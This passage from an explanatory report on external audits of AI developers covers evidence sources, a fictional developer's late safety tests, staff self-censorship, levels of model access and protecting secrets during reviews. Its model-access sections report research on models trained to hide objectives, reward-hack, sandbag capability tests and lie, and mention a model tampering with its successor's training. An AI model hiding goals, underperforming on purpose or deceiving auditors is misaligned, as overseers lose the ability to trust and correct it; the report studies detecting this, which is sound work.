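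However, structural sources mostly describe intentions. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and an incident-handling policy before its 2017 data breach, but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. A reviewer who sees only structural sources may miss a gradual drift away from the rules, and Homewood and colleagues expect the resulting recommendations to be too generic to improve much.

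### Process documents, approval emails and tickets

Procedural sources include written procedures, system documentation, internal reports on experiments or incidents, approval emails, tickets, and interviews with the people who run a process. A ticket is an entry in a work-tracking system that records a request, who handled it and when. A reviewer can use these sources to judge whether a process would work if staff followed it, and often to trace what happened to a particular model.

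Procedural documents sometimes support a useful conclusion by themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss, in which METR assessed the method from documentation, without access to the model's weights and without running its own tests. A reviewer could assess Larkfield's test plan the same way, but would need other evidence to show that staff carried it out.

Procedural records take more preparation to share than charts and minutes. A ticketing system may contain personal data, model details and trade secrets, so company staff may have to redact entries or have the reviewer read them on site. Homewood and colleagues rate process documents and internal reports as low in confidentiality, and system documentation, approval emails and tickets as medium. Gomez and colleagues write that an attacker who learns exactly how a safeguard works can design a way around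 it.

Some records may no longer exist when the reviewer arrives. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which a company had deleted key incident data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated. A reviewer who visits Larkfield in December needs tickets from February, so the company should agree to preserve them before the review period starts. Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees who expect a reviewer to read their communications may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

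### Interviews, meetings and walkthroughs

A control is a specific, checkable measure that reduces a risk, such as Larkfield's rule that an officer must approve a model before anyone uses it. Auditors distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it operates in practice. Operational information mainly helps them judge whether it operates. According to Gomez and colleagues, written procedures existed in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, but audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

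Operational sources include interviews with the staff who do the work, casual conversations, meetings the reviewer attends and message threads. In a walkthrough, the reviewer watches a piece of work from start to finish and notes each step and who is responsible for it. Reviewers can also ask outsiders to confirm what a company says about them. If Larkfield claims that a university laboratory advised on its biology tests, the reviewer could call the laboratory to find out whether it did and how much work was involved.

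Interviews and walkthroughs can reveal habits that nobody wrote down, so the reviewer can make more practical recommendations. But staff may behave better than usual when someone is watching, and a walkthrough in December cannot establish what happened in February. Interviews can cover past events, although people forget dates and may have reasons to leave things out.

Operational evidence is also more disruptive to collect, because several teams must make time for interviews and demonstrations. Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan allows 100 days to audit tests for dangerous cyber abilities and 80 days to audit incident response. Both audits combine interviews with other evidence. Reading large volumes of material is slow too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit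 spent six days on site investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Reviewers reading a year of employees' messages at a large developer could face the same problem.

Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of interviews, casual conversations and meetings as medium, and that of message threads and walkthroughs as high. Threads can be especially sensitive because they may show how staff work around a safeguard under pressure. An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, can gather some of this evidence without arranging every conversation in advance. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between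 evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. METR's team at Anthropic has office space and access to internal systems, so its members can ask questions as they arise.

### Tracing Larkfield's sign-off rule

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether staff followed the sign-off rule for the internal model first used at the end of February. The policy requires both the tests and the officer's approval before first use, and its version history confirms that this rule applied in February.

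The reviewer then reads the officer's signed statement from December that every model met the rule that year. The officer believes this, but had approved the model because a team leader reported in February that the tests were "done", meaning only the main batch. The board minutes for March also record that all models had passed, but the board got this information from the officer, so the minutes and the statement rest on the same misunderstanding.

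The late tests first show up in the tickets. Staff closed the ticket granting engineers access to the model on 27 February but did not close the testing ticket until 6 March. The same comparison shows the other late test, in August. The approval email alone would not have shown either lapse, because the officer approved both models before anyone used them.

The reviewer should not record a breach yet, since the testers might have finished in February and closed the ticket a week late. An engineer who ran the tests explains that the last batch did run until 6 March because another project had taken the computers. She adds that the team leader thought the rule applied only to public releases. Her account rules out a paperwork delay and explains the cause, while the ticket supplies a date that she might have misremembered. The reviewer then sees in a walkthrough that the access system lets people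 in even when the testing ticket is still open. Larkfield could easily fix that, which would probably help more than reminding everyone of the policy.

Procedural evidence provides the first clue here only because staff used tickets. If the team leader had granted access in a chat message, the first clue might have been the engineer's account or the message thread. Structural sources can also reveal a lapse if someone inside the company has already found and recorded it, as in Anthropic's public notice about evaluations that were three days late.

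The value of a piece of evidence depends on how likely the reviewer would be to see it if the company had broken the rule. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the chance that Larkfield complied at 50%. A compliant company would always produce a clean signed statement, but a non-compliant one might do so 80% of the time, because its officer often would not know about the breach. The statement then raises the probability of compliance to only about 56%. If the ticket dates would be in order 95% of the time at a compliant company and 5% of the time at a non-compliant one, finding them in order would raise the probability from 50% to 95%. Board minutes that only repeat the officer's belief would not raise it.

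### The minimum for reasonable assurance

Gomez and colleagues set out which information an auditor needs to give reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two standard grades. Their answer depends on what the audit examines:

| Subject of the audit | Essential information | Supporting information |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who approves a release | Structural and operational | Procedural |
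| Systems, such as security, monitoring and incident response | Procedural, operational and technical | None listed |
| Models, such as their dangerous abilities | Technical | Procedural |

Auditors also need structural and procedural information to plan any audit. If the company withholds essential technical information, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects the conclusions. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than direct inspection of the underlying sensitive evidence. By their standard, the review would probably support only limited assurance about the models themselves.

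These minimums come from the professional standards of internal auditing, and nobody has shown that they would catch violations at an AI developer. They also specify kinds of information rather than amounts, so a reviewer could claim to have operational evidence after interviewing either one engineer or thirty.

Gomez and colleagues probably also undervalue procedural records in audits of governance. They call operational evidence the only way to detect a difference between documented processes and real behaviour, but the reviewer at Larkfield found that difference from ticket dates before speaking to an engineer. For a rule about who must approve something and when, a reviewer should treat approval records and tickets as essential.

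### Why employees hold back

Real employees may not answer as frankly as Larkfield's engineer did. Homewood and colleagues call this problem self-censorship and trace it to psychological, organisational and legal pressures. Employees can fear retaliation from peers as well as managers, since an engineer who reports a late test may be accusing a friend.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a successful launch or a rise in the developer's market value could be a shared reward that tempts a group into dishonesty. Staff who own shares would then have a financial reason to protect the company, even if no manager asked them to keep quiet.

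Employees may not know whether answering a reviewer's question would break their confidentiality agreements. Company lawyers might also prefer that staff answer narrowly, even when the safety team wants them to be open, because a review showing that managers knew about a danger and did nothing could later serve as evidence of negligence.

Shared pressures make extra interviews less useful than they appear, though Homewood and colleagues do not estimate how often employees at AI developers withhold information. Suppose three Larkfield engineers know about a late test and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it. If they decide independently, a reviewer who interviews all three has about a 66% chance of hearing about it. If they have agreed to stay silent, interviewing all three may be no better than interviewing one. The reviewer might learn more from someone outside the team, such as the administrator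 who granted access to the model.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said all three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The dismissals gave OpenAI's employees a new reason to worry about talking to outsiders.

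Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

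KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a similar account from Balesni. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any and called the dismissals "pretextual". Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

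OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of policies on sensitive information. They said the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what the three researchers had outlined in an open letter to the company's safety bodies. They also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

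Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI did not say in the statement what information the researchers had mishandled, and the researchers may not have known or disclosed everything the investigation found. Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The relationship had not ended by November, when OpenAI named METR as one of its four outside assessors.

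The dismissals could discourage candour even if OpenAI was right to make them. The three researchers, who are not neutral witnesses, said their former colleagues were already more reluctant to speak. Their concern is plausible. If a company dismisses someone over contact with a reviewer and does not explain where the limits were, other employees may decide it is safest to say very little.

### Private interviews and other remedies

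On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Keeping managers out of the room removes an obvious source of pressure, but it does not conceal who attended, and it helps less if the company chose the interviewees. A comment from a three-person team may reveal who made it even if the reviewer omits the name. Homewood and colleagues recommend "credibly anonymous" interviews. Reviewers might achieve this by speaking to many people, including some with nothing to report, so that an appointment attracts no attention.

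They also recommend anonymous surveys and reporting systems, and whistleblower protections. Managers can explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should share with the reviewer. After the dispute at OpenAI, putting that explanation in writing before the first interview would be sensible. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This guidance is unusually generous, and staff would find it more reassuring if Anthropic also promised not to punish honest mistakes about what they could disclose.

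Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches. These might encourage Larkfield's engineers to finish their tests on time, but an engineer who would lose a bonus over a late test would have another reason not to mention it. A company could reduce this problem by exempting lapses that employees report themselves.

Reviewers may also be restricted in publishing what employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI. Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

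Asking for corroboration is reasonable, and Larkfield's reviewer would want the ticket dates before publishing an engineer's account. But interviews are most valuable for lapses that left no record, and corroboration for those may not exist. Under Apollo's terms, the public could learn what an employee had said about such a lapse only if OpenAI confirmed it.

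## How much access to the models a reviewer needs

Larkfield's reviewer established from tickets and an interview that the February test was late, without querying the company's models. To find out whether the same model could help someone make a weapon, a reviewer would have to test it or trust someone else's tests. Arguments about access often conflate these questions, although a developer can settle the first by sharing its records but must give access to its models to settle the second.

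### Records and models

Some technical information, such as logs, records past events. A log of test runs can show when each run started and finished, and which model version and settings it used. An access log shows when staff first used the model. With both, Larkfield's reviewer could date the lapse to the hour without relying on tickets, which somebody might have closed late. Access to the model's weights would not help here, because weights do not record when anyone tested the model.

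Logs are much less useful for judging what a model can do, because even a perfect log of a weak test proves only that the test took place and what the model scored.

Some questions need both kinds of evidence. Suppose Larkfield tests one version of a model but deploys a slightly later one, and the log shows no sign of a problem. The reviewer can ask the company to compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare the two. The company does not have to hand over the weights for this. But to check that a reported score is genuine, the reviewer has to rerun at least part of the test on the version that was tested.

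The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had records and worked on seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could study what the agents had done, but not test whether that model would do it again in slightly different circumstances.

Reviewers can also ask for background information about a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this information into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards, and grades disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For training data, minimal disclosure includes a list of excluded topics, and comprehensive disclosure includes controlled searches of the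 dataset. For internal tests, the company might give only a yes-or-no statement, as OpenAI did when it attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own. It could also disclose its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Reviewers can use transcripts to check whether a model scored badly because it lacked the ability or because the test was poorly set up.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

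With black-box access, a reviewer can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its internal workings. Grey-box access adds some internal signals. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and the calculations it performs with them.

Even black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues include four extras in this category:

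- **Visible reasoning**, the text some models write while working towards an answer. It can help a reviewer tell a refusal from an inability, and it sometimes contains dangerous plans that the final answer omits.
- **Versions without safeguards**, which have not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If Larkfield's public model declines to discuss a pathogen, the reviewer has learned about its manners. The version without refusals gives a better idea of what it knows.
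- **Control over the filters** that block dangerous inputs and outputs. By switching them off and on, the reviewer can measure how much protection they provide.
- **Checkpoints**, copies of the model saved at several points during training. A reviewer could use them to see when an ability appeared, or whether a score fell suddenly late in training for no obvious reason.

The main weakness of black-box access is that reviewers cannot try every input. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A reviewer who collects 100 replies has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 replies to bring that chance below 5%.

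Word probabilities, a grey-box signal, can shorten this search. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. A reviewer who can see these probabilities may be able to estimate how likely a given reply is without waiting for the model to produce it. The estimate will be too low if the model could say the same thing in many other ways.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples the reviewer chooses. A little fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, so it gives a more reliable upper estimate of what the model could do. This matters most when customers or thieves could fine-tune the model too. Charnock and colleagues' grey-box category also includes the filters' results for individual messages and a limited view of internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

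White-box access adds full activations and gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input or a weight would change the output. With these, a reviewer can search for weaknesses systematically instead of guessing at promising questions, and can look inside the model for signs that its answer differs from what it represents as true. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Deeper access also carries more risk to the company, since word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's design. However, reviewers can do much of this work while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

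Papers define the categories differently. Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access, while others list it as a benefit of white-box access. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" could therefore leave out access the reviewer needs, such as fine-tuning. Listing each permission individually is safer.

### Three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels. These are separate from the four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the confidence an audit provides.

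| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the four extras above | Mostly minimal, with more detail on safeguards | Minor updates and models that pose low risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and filter verdicts | Adds test methods and deployment settings | Large jumps in capability |
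| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and filters | Adds full test reports, detailed training data and internal access rules | Release decisions that depend on the results |

The first two levels allow at least 20 working days, and AL3 allows more. In practice, access has fallen short of even the lowest level. In 2025, two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, because existing legal and technical safeguards can probably handle the added security risk. They worked from public information, so some companies may have granted more access than the paper records.

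### The case against black-box audits

In 2024 most outside audits of advanced models relied on black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors with white-box access could attack a model more strongly and interpret it more thoroughly. They also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, data and the company's own test results. Because different kinds of access can produce very different audits, they wanted auditors to disclose which kinds they had.

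In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur defended black-box access as the necessary minimum. They pointed out that it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, and claimed that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee now looks too strong, because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in one. But the two positions are compatible, because a reviewer needs to see how a model answers questions and may also need to study its internals to find what the answers don't reveal.

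Neither paper established how much the deeper access helps auditors. Finding out requires an experiment in which the organisers know the right answer and give auditors different levels of access.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to score well by exploiting flaws in its training signal, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to identify it, and three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to outside access did not.

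This is good evidence that outside access can fail where deeper access succeeds, but weak evidence about how often that happens. Only one team worked from the outside, and it might have been unlucky or less skilled. The better-equipped team also had both the training data and the weights, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. If the data provided the decisive clue, Larkfield's reviewer would do better to ask for the training records before the weights.

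In a later game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. Black-box access was again not enough. This matters for safety frameworks because a model that hides an ability could stay below a threshold it should cross.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built 56 versions of an open 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. They trained all 56 not to admit the behaviour, some more rigorously than others. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run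 counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals, by using a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue. Tools that read or altered the internals did worse overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with chat alone, on the models with more rigorous training. One tool, meant to make the target more honest by altering its internal activity, cut overall success to 22.3%. Models altered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued false leads.

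The tools made a large difference in some cases. In one group of models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A tool that translates internal activations into plain descriptions raised this to 14, and the best outside tools raised it to 15. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped.

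These results do not overturn the findings of the 2025 game. The agent may have been bad at using noisy internal evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to draw the right conclusion even when a tool had turned up a relevant clue. Human specialists or stronger agents might do better. The outside tools also gave the agent generous access, since several let it bypass the normal chat format. The agent had no training data to examine. On the group of models that proved hardest to audit, no outside or internal tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

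### Varying access, data and computing power together

Auditors differ in how much access they have to a model, how many queries they have time for (100, say, or 3,000) and how much computing power they have for analysing the answers. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, varied all three at once to see which mattered most and whether plenty of one could make up for a shortage of another.

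The auditor in their experiments is a probe, a small neural network that receives information about the model under audit and estimates the answer to the audit question. They trained each probe on cases where they knew the right answer, then scored it on new cases. They did this 64 times for every combination of access, data and probe size. The lie-detection task alone took 71,680 runs.

| Task | Models audited | Queries or examples | Probe size (parameters) |
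|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a misreported answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier here is a program that takes five numbers and gives a yes-or-no prediction. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only that prediction, or only the reply text for a language model. The next level added the classifier's raw score or a summary of the language model's word probabilities. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.

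#### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If the classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues measured audit quality by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true gap, so a lower error means a better audit.

Data and computing power mattered more than access. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

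This makes sense because the gap is a difference in outputs, which the auditor can already see. The difficulty is having too few outputs, and seeing the classifier's internals does little to make up for that. In the 60% and 45% example, an auditor who simply compared averages from two queries per group would typically be wrong by about 0.5. With 50 queries per group, the typical error falls to about 0.1.

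#### Misreported answers

In the next task, the auditor asks for the model's response to one input, and a dishonest developer sometimes reports its response to a different one. The probe has to separate honest reports from false ones. Goyal and colleagues measured how well it does this by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

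When the probe saw only the predictions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or a no contains no trace of the input. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers have discarded. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but probe size rarely mattered beyond the smallest probes.

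Even with these gains, the average score is only about 0.69, partly because the average includes auditors who had a single query to learn from. Access was necessary to catch this deception, but an auditor with full access and almost no data still performed poorly.

#### Lies by language models

For the final task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts from four open models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are their sizes in billions of parameters). Each model had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then asked whether simple statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction.

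Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The value of access varied greatly between models. Using the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma; full access added 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A rule requiring the same access for every model would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

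### How to read a level curve

A level curve in these experiments joins combinations of resources that produce the same audit quality, just as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. A reader can use the curve to see how much of one resource would replace another.

On Mistral, the largest probe scored 0.883 on average with word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 180 transcripts, it averaged 0.884. For this model and this kind of lie, seeing a single hidden layer made up for having about 2,800 fewer transcripts.

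The trade-off between transcripts and hidden layers is different for Qwen. Without hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.884, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.983. No amount of data that Goyal and colleagues tried made up for the missing layer. If Larkfield offered its reviewer more transcripts instead of any hidden layers, they might be a fair substitute for a model like Mistral but a poor one for a model like Qwen. Neither Larkfield nor the reviewer would know which without running the experiment.

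When a curve runs parallel to one resource's axis, adding more of that resource has no effect. In the misreporting task, an auditor who sees only predictions stays at 0.50, so offering that auditor another thousand queries would not help.

Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, say that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", citing a hidden flaw that is very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since Charnock and colleagues also accept that deeper access or better information could partly make up for a short review, and Goyal and colleagues found a task where one resource could not replace another. Whether such a replacement is possible depends on whether the information the auditor needs is present, even faintly, in what the auditor can already see.

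### How far the experiments apply to real reviews

Two of the three tasks used classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, far smaller than a frontier model. The third used large models but tested only one audit question, on benchmark transcripts rather than realistic conversations. None of the experiments let the auditor fine-tune the model or see its weights or training data, so the results don't show how much that access would help.

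The simulated auditors also lacked some human abilities, such as asking a follow-up question after an odd answer. The probes had to work with whatever queries they received. "Computing power" meant only the size of the probe. Training a probe for lie detection took less than half a minute on average, and a real reviewer would probably use far more computing power to run long tests on the developer's model. The finding that extra computing power helps little in detecting lies therefore doesn't justify a small testing budget.

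Goyal and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because a better-designed audit might achieve more with the same resources. This does not mean that a real reviewer would do at least as well. The probes learned from examples that somebody had already labelled as honest or dishonest, which Larkfield's reviewer might not have. The published contour plots also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a reviewer in the field has no way to pick the best run afterwards. (The Mistral and Qwen figures above are averages.)

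A detector's alarms are less reliable when lies are rare than they are on the benchmark, which contains roughly similar numbers of lies and honest replies. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and that one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 replies, it will flag 95 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. A reviewer could use such a detector to choose transcripts for closer reading, but not to support an accusation against a developer.

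The most serious problem was that the probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lie they had not learned from, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie was choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. This matters because a reviewer looking for deception in a new model can seldom know in advance what form it will take.

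### Whether more access is always better

Extra access sometimes worsens a reviewer's results, even though the reviewer is free to ignore it. On the multiple-choice lies, the Llama probes scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 when the hidden layers were added. With access to the models' internals, more training examples also slightly lowered the probes' average score on unfamiliar lies. This is probably because the probes learned details peculiar to one kind of lie. The AuditBench agent had a similar problem when a misleading tool drew it away from questions that would have worked.

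The effect was not universal, as full access raised the score on Qwen's false denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87. The evidence therefore supports giving reviewers deep access for questions about deception and hidden behaviour, provided they have the time and skill to check what they find, but not the idea that white-box access automatically makes a review better. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with little time are unlikely to be able to use extensive information. Learning to read activations also leaves a reviewer less time for other work.

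A reviewer should begin with the question and ask for the access it requires. For Larkfield, the requests might look like this:

| Question | Useful access |
|---|---|
| Did staff finish the tests before anyone used the model? | Test logs, access logs and file fingerprints |
| Is the reported test score correct? | Black-box access to the same version, with the original test materials |
| Could a determined user get dangerous help? | A version without safeguards, fine-tuning, and control over the filters |
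| Does the model hide an ability or objective? | Internal activations and training data, alongside extensive outside testing |

A company may have sound security reasons for refusing the last request, but those reasons do not apply to the first, which Larkfield could meet without exposing any model weights.

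## Who controls what the reviewer sees and reports

A developer that agrees to a review can still hold back files, choose which employees the reviewer meets and cut passages from the report before publication. Some of these limits protect secrets that would make everyone less safe if they leaked, but others can determine what the review finds.

### What developers want to protect

A model's weights are probably the most dangerous thing to lose. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. Homewood and colleagues also worry about the unwritten know-how of training a model, which a rival could use without the weights. Anthropic says it shows reviewers material that it will not publish because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially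 sensitive.

Even the ability to send a model questions carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used such access to work out features of a model's design, extract training data or copy its abilities into another model. But anyone with an account can try this on a public model, so the argument is stronger for unreleased models.

A reviewer who reads chat transcripts may see medical questions or business plans from customers who never agreed to share them. Under US law, a company that shows an outside reviewer its confidential communications with its lawyers can lose privilege, the protection that normally stops an opponent in court from demanding them. This is a serious concern for OpenAI while California is suing it.

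Besides the count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties in other industries, Homewood and colleagues give one example that involves a review, the theft of customer data from the bank Capital One. They attribute it to an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later exploited it. At the 2022 trial, however, US prosecutors said that a former Amazon engineer found the weakness with a tool she had written to scan for badly configured accounts. If the prosecutors were right, the case is weak evidence that reviewers are dangerous.

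Attackers can also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so a developer can reasonably ask how it stores them.

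A review may also make a company more secure if the reviewer finds a weakness before an attacker does. Homewood and colleagues note that banks and cloud companies, which have some of the strictest security needs, routinely let private firms review their security.

### Protecting secrets during a review

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer with two late tests, lets four outsiders examine its internal models. It checks their backgrounds as it would for new employees and has them sign confidentiality agreements. Each gets a company laptop that records every file they open and blocks copying to other devices. If a secret later reaches a rival, Larkfield can see who had read it.

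Larkfield considers its plans for guarding the weights too sensitive even for these laptops. Only one reviewer, a security specialist, may read the plans, in a locked room at the company's office. She leaves her phone outside, signs for the documents and returns them before she goes, and an employee escorts her through the building. The other three reviewers can study test records and approval emails without learning how to reach the weights.

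Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which part of the audit team sees certain information on site under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. For this to work, the specialist must be free to tell her colleagues what the plans imply for their conclusion, because otherwise they would have to sign a finding they could not explain.

A secure enclave can protect both sides during a test of the model itself. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read while a program runs. The test could proceed as follows:

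1. Larkfield and the reviewer inspect the test program and agree on what it may output.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the program, which lets both sides check that nobody has changed it.
3. Larkfield loads the encrypted weights, and the reviewer loads the encrypted test questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

The reviewer never holds the weights, and Larkfield cannot train the model on the questions because it never sees them. But if the agreed output is only a score, the reviewer cannot look into an odd answer. Researchers have found ways to break some enclaves, so the method lowers the risk of theft without removing it.

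Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly with the reviewer. However, the Hugging Face investigators found AI agents unreliable at such analysis, and a reviewer who cannot see the original document would have trouble noticing the mistakes.

### How a developer's choices can shape the result

Reviewers can accept most of these precautions and still object to the company choosing what they examine. Suppose Larkfield hands over the test records for 17 of its 20 models, and all 17 are in order. If two of the 20 models were late and the reviewer had picked the three to omit at random, the chance of omitting both late ones would be (3 × 2) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 1.6%. A clean result would then be good evidence that Larkfield did not have two late models. If Larkfield picked the three, it could have left out both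 late models, and the reviewer would still have read 17 clean records.

A company's choice of interviewees can mislead a reviewer even if the company intends no deception. A manager who has to suggest employees for interviews will naturally think of people who know the testing process well, and they are probably the people most likely to follow it.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made the reviewers' case in September 2026 for giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before then, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own controls,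 such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

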